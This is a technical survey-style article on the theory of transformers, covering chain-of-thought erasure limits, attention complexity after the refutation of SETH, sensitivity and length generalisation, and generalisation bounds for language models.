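- **Locality.** The model produces its answer in one pass over the finished chain. Some shallow circuit that reads the input and the chain can therefore match the model's accuracy, so all the serial work must take place in the chain.

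For random A5 lists, accuracy is at most 1/60, the accuracy of a random guess, plus a term that vanishes faster than any fixed power of 1/n. This result depends on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 does not contain NC1. He and colleagues assume that every constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit family with majority gates fails on some A5 list at every sufficiently large length.

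If no shallow circuit can compute the product of every list of group elements, then none can do noticeably better than guessing on random lists, which is a much stronger limitation. Given a list g₁, …, gₙ with product y, choose random elements h₀, …, hₙ of the group and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new list is uniformly random, and its product is h₀⁻¹yhₙ because the inner terms cancel. A shallow circuit that does better than guessing on random lists therefore gives some information about y for any original list. Combining this information from many randomised lists recovers y, so such a circuit could be used to build a shallow circuit that solves every list.

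At constant precision, parity plays the same role with a ceiling of about 1/2, and that result needs no conjecture.

### What happens when the chain is erased

He and colleagues trained small transformers on word problems for several groups. With four layers and a full chain of thought, the models scored 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain, they scored between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 1/60 ≈ 0.0167 expected from random guessing. After reinforcement learning on lists of 32 permutations, models scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

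Models trained without a chain of thought could follow the running product for about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. An eight-layer model scored 0.886 on lists of 64, far above the 1/60 expected from guessing. The theorem applies only to sufficiently long lists, so these results don't contradict it.

Some of the failures in these experiments come from training rather than the ceiling. Models whose chains recorded only every second product, or fewer, stayed at the level of guessing, although four layers can easily multiply two permutations in one pass. On A4 × Z5, a solvable group with a ceiling of 1, models without a chain scored only 1/4 on lists of 128. Models trained with a chain also fell to guessing on every group when the chain was erased, including on addition modulo 60, where the ceiling is again 1. So although the theorem predicts a large drop after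 erasure on a serial task, such a drop doesn't show that a task is serial.

The same problem affects the tests on larger models. He and colleagues described the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest model scored 0.62 on lists of four and 0.29 on lists of eight. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 0.030, and the models did equally badly on the solvable groups.

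The mathematics tests used three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-32B. The researchers edited each chain of thought and then made the model answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler reduced accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. On the harder AIME contest problems, it reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.82 on the 2024 set and 0.69 on the 2025 set. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling its tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing it.

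These losses show that the models relied on what their chains contained. Much of that content may be the answer itself. With only the first half of its chain kept, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, and that half already contained the answer for 38.3% of the problems. The best possible one-pass score on these benchmarks is unknown, so a different model might solve many of the same problems without a chain. The theorem for A5, by contrast, covers every transformer, but only for long enough lists and only if the conjecture holds.

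### Why attention takes quadratic time

Standard attention compares every query with every key. At 100,000 tokens, this produces 10 billion scores per head in each layer, or about half as many with a causal mask, and doubling the length quadruples the work. A long chain of thought adds computation because each new token attends to every earlier one. For n tokens and vectors of dimension d, the queries, keys and values contain only about n times d numbers, so a much faster method seems conceivable.

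In 2023, Alman and Song showed that, for vectors with about log n entries, how fast attention can be approximated depends sharply on the size of the entries. If the entries are much smaller than √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. If they are of order √log n and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds, no algorithm running in time n^(2−q), for any fixed q > 0, can guarantee this accuracy on every input.

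SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for N variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each with at most k terms. Trying every assignment takes about 2ᴺ steps. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)N) steps.

1. Split the variables into two halves and list the 2^(N/2) assignments of each half. Give each assignment a vector with one entry per clause, 0 if it already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments satisfy the formula together exactly when their vectors are orthogonal, meaning that they never both have a 1 in the same place. In an example from Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the combined assignment works.
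2. Turn the search for an orthogonal pair into a search for an approximately closest pair of binary vectors.
3. Use these vectors as queries and keys. The attention scores encode their distances, and the output reveals a close pair.

If attention took n^1.9 steps, then with n = 2^(N/2) this reduction would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps for every k, which SETH rules out.

*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to very rough approximations. When all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. Assuming SETH, no algorithm that is faster than quadratic by a fixed power of n can guarantee a smaller error on every input.

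### After the refutation of SETH

In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted SETH. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the new algorithms solve k-SAT for every fixed k in time

2^O(N log log N / √log N).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than N. Ignoring constants, the factor log log N / √log N is 1 at N = 65,536 and is still 0.75 at N = 2⁶⁴.

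The attention theorems show that fast attention would make SETH false. Since SETH is false, they no longer give any reason to think that fast attention is impossible. The refutation doesn't provide a fast attention algorithm either, because the argument only turns k-SAT problems into attention problems and not the reverse, so the lower bounds could still be true. The A5 ceiling depends on a different conjecture, so the refutation doesn't affect it.

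The natural replacement is the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm running in n^(2−δ) steps can find an orthogonal pair among two lists of n binary vectors, each with c log n entries. SETH implies this hypothesis, but the hypothesis could hold even if SETH is false. Huang and Chen (2026) point out in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that Alman and Song's reduction already passes through orthogonal vectors, so their bound holds under the weaker hypothesis. Haverbeck and colleagues start from the same closest-pair result, so the same replacement probably works for their theorem.

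The orthogonal vectors hypothesis was still open in early November 2026, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). Chukhin proves unconditionally that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve the problem, for any fixed ε > 0, when the number of entries in each vector is a sufficiently large power of log n. But this bound doesn't apply to general algorithms, and the refutation of SETH removed one of the main reasons to believe the hypothesis. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted a related conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that another related conjecture is false.

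Researchers proposed or revived several other assumptions that autumn, but each gives less than the quadratic lower bound for attention requires. Brunner and colleagues return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(N^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. This hypothesis recovers many lower bounds for problems that take exponential time, with a small loss in the exponent. It doesn't recover the quadratic bound by the route above, because it allows k-SAT algorithms that take 2^(0.95N) steps.

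Brunner and colleagues also note that a version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length remains open. This version would support the hardness of orthogonal vectors with one entry per clause, but no known method reduces the number of clauses enough to shorten the vectors to c log n entries.

Zhou uses a third assumption, about a special family of formulas whose clauses grow slowly with N. It implies that no deterministic algorithm solves the orthogonal vectors problem in n^(2−δ) steps for n vectors with slightly more than (log n)² entries each. For a million vectors, (log₂ n)² is about 400, while many attention heads use vectors with 128 entries. Zhou applies the result to comparing strings and doesn't discuss attention.

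Huang and Chen give a subquadratic attention algorithm for vectors of any fixed dimension d ≥ 2. Up to logarithmic factors, it takes about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, however large the entries are. This is almost linear for d = 2 or 3 and n^(4/3) for d = 4, but n^1.97 for d = 128. With d = 128 and a million tokens, the saving over n² is a factor of about 1.5, before counting hidden factors that depend on the dimension. Practical methods save much more by exploiting patterns in typical inputs, such as attention that concentrates on a few tokens. The lower bounds don't rule this out, because they concern guarantees that hold for every input.

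## Which functions transformers learn, and where they fail on longer inputs

In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed transformer weights that compute parity, but found that training could not reach such weights in practice. Transformers trained on parity often fail, and solutions that work on short strings break down on longer ones, although recurrent networks learn the task easily. Like parity, majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros) is in TC0 and requires counting, but transformers learn it well. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the difference to how strongly each function depends on single input symbols.

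### Sensitivity on three bits

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given input is the number of bits that would each flip the answer if changed alone. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs of the same length.

- **Dictator.** The answer copies one chosen bit, such as the first. Only that bit matters, so the sensitivity is 1 at every input and the average is 1.
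- **Majority.** At 000 and 111, no single change flips the answer. At 110, changing either 1 flips it, but changing the 0 doesn't. All six mixed strings have sensitivity 2, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5.
- **Parity.** Every change flips the answer, so the average is 3.

The gap in average sensitivity widens as inputs get longer. At 101 bits, the average is 1 for a dictator, about 8 for majority, where it grows like √n, and 101 for parity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats sensitivity as the discrete counterpart of smoothness and finds that transformers tend to compute less sensitive functions than recurrent networks do when both have random weights.

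### Why the weights for parity are isolated

As in Hahn's 2020 theorem, flipping one of n bits typically changes the output of attention by only about 1/n. The transformer has to magnify this change to produce a different answer. Layer normalisation can do so because it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which may be tiny.

Suppose that attention over 100 tokens produces the vector (1.01, 0.99), and that flipping one bit changes it to (0.99, 1.01). Normalisation turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the change in each entry grows from 0.02 to 2. Suppose also that a small error in the weights adds 0.1 to the first entry. The two vectors become (1.11, 0.99) and (1.09, 1.01), and normalisation turns both into (1, −1), so flipping the bit no longer has any effect. With 10,000 tokens, the flip would move each entry by only 0.0002, and an error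 of 0.001 would hide it.

Hahn and Rofin prove a general version of this trade-off:

C · (average squared magnification) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n

Here C depends on the size of the weights, H is the number of heads, and the magnification is the product of the largest normalisation factors in each layer. The right side stays bounded for majority and dictators, but for parity it grows roughly like √n, so the weights or the magnification must grow too.

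A second theorem gives a lower bound on the sharpness of the loss, which Hahn and Rofin measure by the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction, rather than by the largest curvature. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and the width is more than 12 times the depth, the sharpness on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity, this bound is close to 1, the squared error of a model that outputs 0 for every string, and it holds however small the weight change is, once the inputs are long enough. For majority and dictators, the bound tends to zero.

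This also explains why transformers trained on parity fail on longer strings. Even if some setting of the weights is correct at every length, training will stop near it rather than exactly on it, and the remaining error matters more as the input grows.

In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity between 4 and 30 bits. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. During training on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same moment. They discarded runs that did not converge, so the results don't measure how often training finds these solutions.

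They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled by random functions. The transformers' answers on the remaining strings made the whole function less sensitive than the true one.

Writing intermediate steps removes the problem. If the model outputs the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only two symbols, the new bit and the previous parity. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. Circuit bounds don't predict this benefit, since parity is in TC0 and the bounds therefore don't rule out computing it without a chain of thought.

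The theorems cover transformers without a causal mask. They describe the shape of the loss, not the path gradient descent takes through it, so although a sharp minimum is harder to reach and stay in, they don't prove that training must fail to reach it.

### What random weights compute

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replace the average with a count of the inputs at which no single change flips the answer. Majority has two such inputs at length 3 and exponentially many at large lengths. Parity and dictators have none. The paper proves that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights, width D and L layers has at least

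N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such inputs at every sufficiently large length N. Random weights therefore almost surely fail to compute parity on long inputs, and they also fail to copy the first bit.

The paper calls such functions unlearnable, but its result applies only to long enough inputs. For D = 512 and L = 6, the formula gives more strings than exist when N is below 312, so the guarantee can't apply to inputs shorter than that. In the paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths. Training also moves weights towards a target, so it may reach a region that random weights almost never hit. For majority, Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute it fill a region of positive volume, which would fit how easily transformers learn it.

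### Low sensitivity and robustness

A function whose output stays the same under most small input changes should also tolerate noise. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a yes-or-no function gives different answers on an input and a noisy copy. If each bit has a 10% chance of being replaced with a random bit, this probability is at most 5% when the function's highest sensitivity is 1, and at most 31% when it is 3.

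For images and text, they add random noise to one token at a time (an image patch or the vector for part of a word) and record the share of tokens for which this changes the prediction.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | 0.0827 and 0.3673 (convolutional) |
| ImageNet, larger images | 0.0191 | 0.0342 (convolutional) |
| MRPC, pairs of sentences | 0.002 | 0.15 (recurrent) |
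| QQP, pairs of questions | 0.03 | 0.09 (recurrent) |

On CIFAR-10 images with 14 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated weather, the transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks in almost every case. Vasudeva and colleagues then trained a transformer with an extra penalty on sensitivity, which made it even more robust, especially to noise and blur, and lowered one measure of sharpness from 39.2 to 9.0. This is better evidence than the comparison between architectures, because the architecture stayed the same. However, the penalty itself used noisy images, so the model was partly trained to be accurate on them.

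The evidence about language is weaker. Vasudeva and colleagues tested robustness to corruption only on images. In the main text experiments, the noise had a variance of 15, compared with about 1 for the normalised embeddings, so the test was closer to overwriting a word than to misspelling it. A variance of 4 gave similar results. They also replaced softmax attention with a linear version in their proof that transformers favour simple functions.

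A preference for insensitive functions can also lead to the wrong answer. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026) trained models on inputs with random errors and tested whether they recovered the rule for clean inputs. Transformers succeeded on several parity and majority functions of a few bits, where recurrent networks failed. But for many functions, the best predictor from noisy inputs is less sensitive than the true rule, and transformers learned that predictor instead.

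### Programs that predict success at longer lengths

A model generalises in length if it learns from short inputs and stays accurate on longer ones. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) predict when this happens by checking whether the task has a program in C-RASP, a small programming language.

A C-RASP program works at every position of the input at once. It can test which symbol a position holds, combine tests with "and" and "not", and count the positions so far that pass a test. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. Majority takes two counts and one comparison. The version that Huang, Yang and colleagues use also allows tests of nearby positions and of repeating patterns such as every second position. The following program checks whether a string contains "ab":

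1. Mark each position that holds a b and comes directly after an a.
2. At each position, count the marks so far.
3. Accept if the count at the last position is at least 1.

For the string baab, the counts are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the program accepts.

No C-RASP program can decide whether the number of ones in an arbitrary string is odd, but a program can decide whether a string of only a's has even length, because it can use the repeating pattern of positions. C-RASP programs also cannot decide whether the last symbol other than e is a b, although a machine with two states can.

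The main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, the learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2, then chooses nearly the simplest transformer with context length n that matches them. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly position alone directs attention to distant tokens. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for all sufficiently large n, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n.

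The proof uses the fact that only finitely many underlying algorithms fall below any fixed level of complexity. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite input length, so once the training data reach the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms fit the data.

To show that some tasks have no such program, Huang, Yang and colleagues split the input into halves of N symbols and give each half to a different person. If a task has a program, the first person needs to send only about log N bits for the second to finish the transformer's computation. Copying an arbitrary string requires sending about N bits, so it has no program. Adding long numbers has none either. Copying is possible if no symbol repeats, because the model can find the current symbol in the original and output the one after it.

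To test these predictions, Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of length up to 50, and measured accuracy at lengths 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised on the languages with programs and failed on those without, and the algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. All of these tasks are in TC0, so membership in TC0 cannot predict which ones transformers generalise on.

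The researchers chose training settings that worked at lengths up to 100, which made the test a little easier than the training length suggests. The theory covers only models with a learned vector for each position or no position information. Many current language models instead use rotary encodings, which represent relative positions. The theorem guarantees success when a program exists, but it doesn't rule out success without one.

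### How long the training strings must be

The theorem doesn't give the length at which generalisation begins. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees generally omit this length too, and that scaling laws don't provide it. Scaling laws may predict the loss well, but adding parameters or examples often doesn't determine whether a model handles longer inputs.

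In October 2026, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* proved that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. The proof combines the two into one finite machine with a state that it reaches when they disagree. If any input leads to that state, some input no longer than C does. So when some fixed-precision transformer computes the target, a learned one that matches the target up to length C is correct on all strings.

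Checking every string is rarely feasible, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ binary strings of length 50 or less. The paper therefore also derives bounds for random samples. Its practical point is its subtitle, *A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones*.

### Learning a chain of thought that extends

These guarantees assume a learner that fits its data perfectly. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, November 2025) proves that gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer without position information to track a state through a series of moves, writing down each intermediate state. Some of these state-tracking tasks, like the A5 word problem, are among the hardest in NC1.

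How far the skill extends depends on how many moves lead from one state to another. If the state is the full order of five cards, exactly one of the 120 possible rearrangements leads from a given order to another. If the state is only the place of one card, 24 rearrangements take it from the first place to the third, and attention is less able to single out the relevant move from the others in the prompt.

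When exactly one move connects each pair of states, a model trained on problems of constant length works up to length dᶜ, where d is the maximum length in the setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1. When many moves connect the same pair, as with the single card, the model works only up to a constant multiple of the training length. In this second case, each round of training the model on its own written solutions doubles the length it can solve, so going from 4 moves to 1,024 takes eight rounds. Experiments with small models matched both predictions. The proof doesn't cover deep models or ordinary text.

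### Rare errors in remembering one bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests transformers on a very simple memory task. Each instruction is "write", "ignore" or "read", followed by a bit. After "read", the model must output the bit from the most recent "write". In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. The task resembles finding the last symbol other than e, which no C-RASP program can do.

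In the training data, 10% of instructions were writes and 80% were ignores. Transformers appeared to learn the task perfectly when the test data had the same proportions, but they made scattered errors when 98% of instructions were ignores and when only 10% were. Long gaps between writes are rare in training, since the chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. This may explain the errors on the first of these two tests, but it can't explain those on the second, where the last write was usually close. A one-layer recurrent network trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

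Two layers of attention are enough to represent the task, so the failures come from the solution reached in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors may occur because attention spreads over too many tokens or concentrates on the wrong write. They proved that in a simple one-layer model, even attention to a single position can land on the wrong one unless the weights meet an exact condition. They also found a trained model that attended to an early write instead of the latest one.

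The best remedy was adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data. Six of the 25 runs trained this way made no detectable errors. Larger models and more ordinary data helped much less. A penalty that sharpened attention cut errors about tenfold, but among 10,625 trained transformers, no change other than the new training data reliably removed them.

Language models of 2023 with around 10 billion parameters could do the task in plain English, but they made occasional errors, and more of them as the text got longer. Those error rates don't apply to current models, which are much larger and often write out intermediate steps. Writing out steps helps with long tasks of this kind, although a lookup within a single step can still fail. Liu and colleagues proposed that such errors cause some of the false statements language models make about text in their input, but they didn't test this.

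### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. A two-layer model and a 12-layer model each got fewer than 1% of the products right. About 80% of the individual digits were correct, which suggests trouble with particular digits.

To find each digit, add the products in its column and the carry from the column before. For 47 × 86, working from the right:

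1. 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4.
2. 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84, so write 4 and carry 8.
3. 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so write 40.

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on four products of single digits in its own column and, through the carry, on six from earlier columns. The models quickly learned the answer's two rightmost digits and its leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never learned the four in between. The loss on those four digits stopped falling, and the models did not combine the distant digits they needed.

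A two-layer model of the same size reached 100% when its training began with written working and then removed eight tokens at each stage until none remained. Bai and colleagues found that this model's first layer stored products of pairs of digits at earlier positions, where the second layer could collect them. They also trained a model without written working, but with an extra loss for predicting each column's sum, including the carry, and it reached 99%. Suitable weights therefore existed, but training with the usual loss did not reach them. The extra loss is specific to multiplication, so it isn't a general remedy.

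Size may matter more than the comparison of 2-layer and 12-layer models suggests. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. The layout of the problem matters too. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the digits in a single line. When the digits are arranged in a grid, multiplication needs only repeated local steps, and a model with 321 parameters can do it. This model also uses a different architecture, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary transformer could learn the task from text.

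By 2025, some commercial models could multiply numbers with several digits. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because the models call a calculator or run code. A current model can also write out its working. The failure is therefore in training a model to give the answer directly, and it doesn't limit what a complete system can calculate.

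## Measuring complexity and explaining generalisation

Theories of generalisation try to explain why a function that fits its training data also works on new data. The classical guarantee, uniform convergence, holds only if the available functions are simple enough for the amount of data. For many years, researchers usually measured simplicity by the number of parameters.

### Why counting parameters fails

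In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, although the labels had no relation to the images. Networks of the same size classified new images well when trained on correct labels, so the number of parameters can't explain why networks generalise in one case and not the other.

A second surprise was double descent. In many cases, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which a perfect fit first becomes possible, and then falls again. In the textbook account, test error falls at first and then rises once the model starts to fit noise, with no second fall.

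Linear regression shows why. Suppose there are 100 training examples with independent Gaussian inputs, and the noise in the outputs has variance 1. If several settings of the p weights fit equally well, we choose the one nearest the origin. On average, the noise in the training data then adds p/(99 − p) to the squared test error when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

| Weights p | Test error due to noise |
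|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near p = 100, barely one setting of the weights fits the data, and its weights must be large to match the noise. With 1,000 weights, many settings fit perfectly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across them. That setting also misses part of the true signal, so a larger model isn't always better.

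### A bound from compression

A better measure of complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the trained model. If C bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2^C possibilities, however many parameters it has. A bound on its loss for new data follows in three steps.

1. Take one model, fixed before anyone collects the data, whose loss always lies in a range of width Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true average loss exceeds its average on n independent examples by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²).
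2. The chance that this happens for any of the 2^C models is at most 2^C times as large.
3. Set this chance equal to δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

true loss − training loss ≤ Δ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a model of 8 billion bits and a trillion examples, C ln 2 is about 5.5 billion. With δ = 0.01, the other term is 4.6, which is negligible, and the square root in the bound is 0.053. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the true error rate is at most 5.3 percentage points above the training error rate.

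The formula also handles random labels correctly. A set of n random yes-or-no labels contains n bits of information, so a network that has memorised them takes at least about n bits to describe. The square root is then at least √(ln 2 / 2) = 0.59, so the bound guarantees nothing, since guessing gives an error of 0.5.

The formula applies only to the compressed model, which may perform worse than the original, and the compression scheme can't depend on the training data.

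Language models need a further adjustment because the usual loss grows without limit as the probability of the true token approaches zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) mix the model's predictions with a small share α of random guessing. With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this limits the loss to a range of 18.8 bits. The mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the training loss, and the 8-billion-bit model's gap is at most 0.053 × 18.8 ≈ 1 bit per token.

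### Why dependent tokens need a martingale

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it. One solution is to count whole documents as the examples, but this makes n much smaller. With 10 million documents instead of a trillion tokens, the square root for the 8-billion-bit model rises from 0.053 to about 17.

Lotfi and colleagues therefore had to compress their models drastically. They started from random weights, which a short seed can reproduce, and trained only a small vector that determines how those weights change. For a model with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 70.76 without this method and 15.62 for random guessing. This was the first useful bound of its kind for a language model. But the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for the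 ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead. At each position, they subtract the expected loss, given the text so far, from the actual loss. This difference averages zero whatever came before, so the running total is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to martingales, then gives a bound of the same form, with n equal to the number of tokens.

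The martingale bound covers less than the original. It limits the average loss on new next tokens drawn for the contexts in the training data, but doesn't cover new contexts. If a context always has the same continuation, a model can memorise it without any penalty. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow several continuations, so memorising the one in the training data isn't enough.

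Dependence between tokens doesn't necessarily slow learning. According to EPFL's *Theoretical foundation of LLMs*, martingale methods show that long contexts don't make learning less efficient in linear models of sequences.

### Bounds for real language models

With so many more examples, ordinary rounding of the weights compresses the models enough. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the following bounds for published models. They used 9 billion tokens of web text for GPT-2, and 1.2 trillion tokens and 2-bit weights for LLaMA-2.

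| Model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA-2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA-2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Within each family, the bound gets worse as the model grows, although the larger models predict text better. At 2 bits per weight, the square root is about 0.064 for 7 billion parameters and 0.20 for 70 billion. This increase outweighs the improvement in training loss. The bounds prove that these models generalise to some extent, but they don't explain why larger models are better.

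The bounds also certify little benefit from long contexts. Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Markov chains, which predict the next token by counting what followed the last k tokens in the training data. The chain with the best bound, 10.5, used one token of context. With four tokens, the table of counts was so large that the bound rose to 22.4. A GPT-2 model limited to four tokens of context reached 7.9, so it had learned something much more compact than a table. With 1,024 tokens of context, the bound improved only to 7.6.

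Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, ask what happens when data and model size grow together. They assume about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. Their bound uses a version of Freedman's inequality, which is tighter than Azuma's when the losses vary little around their expected values:

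gap ≤ c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + quantisation gap

Here V is the vocabulary size, and c is the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens. Σ measures how much the losses vary, √(2c) is the loss added by mixing in random guesses, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding the weights. For typical values (a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter), Finzi and colleagues take c ≈ 1/9. The four terms are then 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which total about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. With the same c, the main term of the Azuma bound would be 2.6 nats instead of 1.22.

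The bound improved with model size on the Pythia models, a family with public weights and training data. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, c stays constant, so the two largest terms don't shrink, and the improvement comes from the lower training loss and the two smaller terms.

Finzi and colleagues therefore also estimate how much information the model gains during training. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token with the current model, and both then train their copies on it. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training, and at the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the length of the text when encoded with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model.

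For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as 600,000 √N bits for N parameters. Storing 4 bits per parameter takes 4N bits, so the new estimate is smaller only above about 22 billion parameters, which is more than the largest Pythia model has. The estimate may also be too low, because the finished model might not give the shortest encoding of the text. It also takes the shape of the loss curve as given, so it doesn't explain why models absorb so little information per token.

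*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active features in a model's internal representations instead of the number of weights. With 200,000 calibration samples, its bounds are 14.84 for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for guessing. These bounds are much looser than the token-level bounds but need far less data.

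### Singular learning theory

A compression bound depends on how good the compression scheme is. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures complexity from the shape of the loss around a solution. A model is singular when many settings of the weights produce the same function, as happens in nearly all neural networks.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. After n examples, a region of weights around a solution has a total probability proportional to e^(−F). The quantity F, called the free energy, is approximately

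F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's loss and λ is its learning coefficient. The second term comes from the volume of good weights. With n examples, the learner can't reliably distinguish losses that differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. At ε = 1/n this volume is n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

Two losses with two weights each show the difference. In both cases, the weights lie between −1 and 1.

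- **Ordinary minimum, w₁² + w₂².** The weights with loss at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.
- **Singular minimum, w₁²w₂².** This is the loss of a network that outputs w₁w₂x when the right answer is always 0 and x² averages 1. The good weights form a cross along the two axes, with area 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2.

At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003 and the cross has an area of 0.22, about 700 times as large. For n = 10,000, the term λ log n is 9.2 for the ordinary minimum and 4.6 for the singular one. The logarithm in the area of the cross lowers the 4.6 by a further log log n, or about 2.2.

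For a model with d weights, λ is d/2 at an ordinary minimum and smaller at a singular one. For a Bayesian learner, the average excess loss on new data is about λ/n, so a model with a huge number of weights can generalise well if λ is small. Curvature alone doesn't capture this, because at a singular minimum the loss is flat to second order in some directions.

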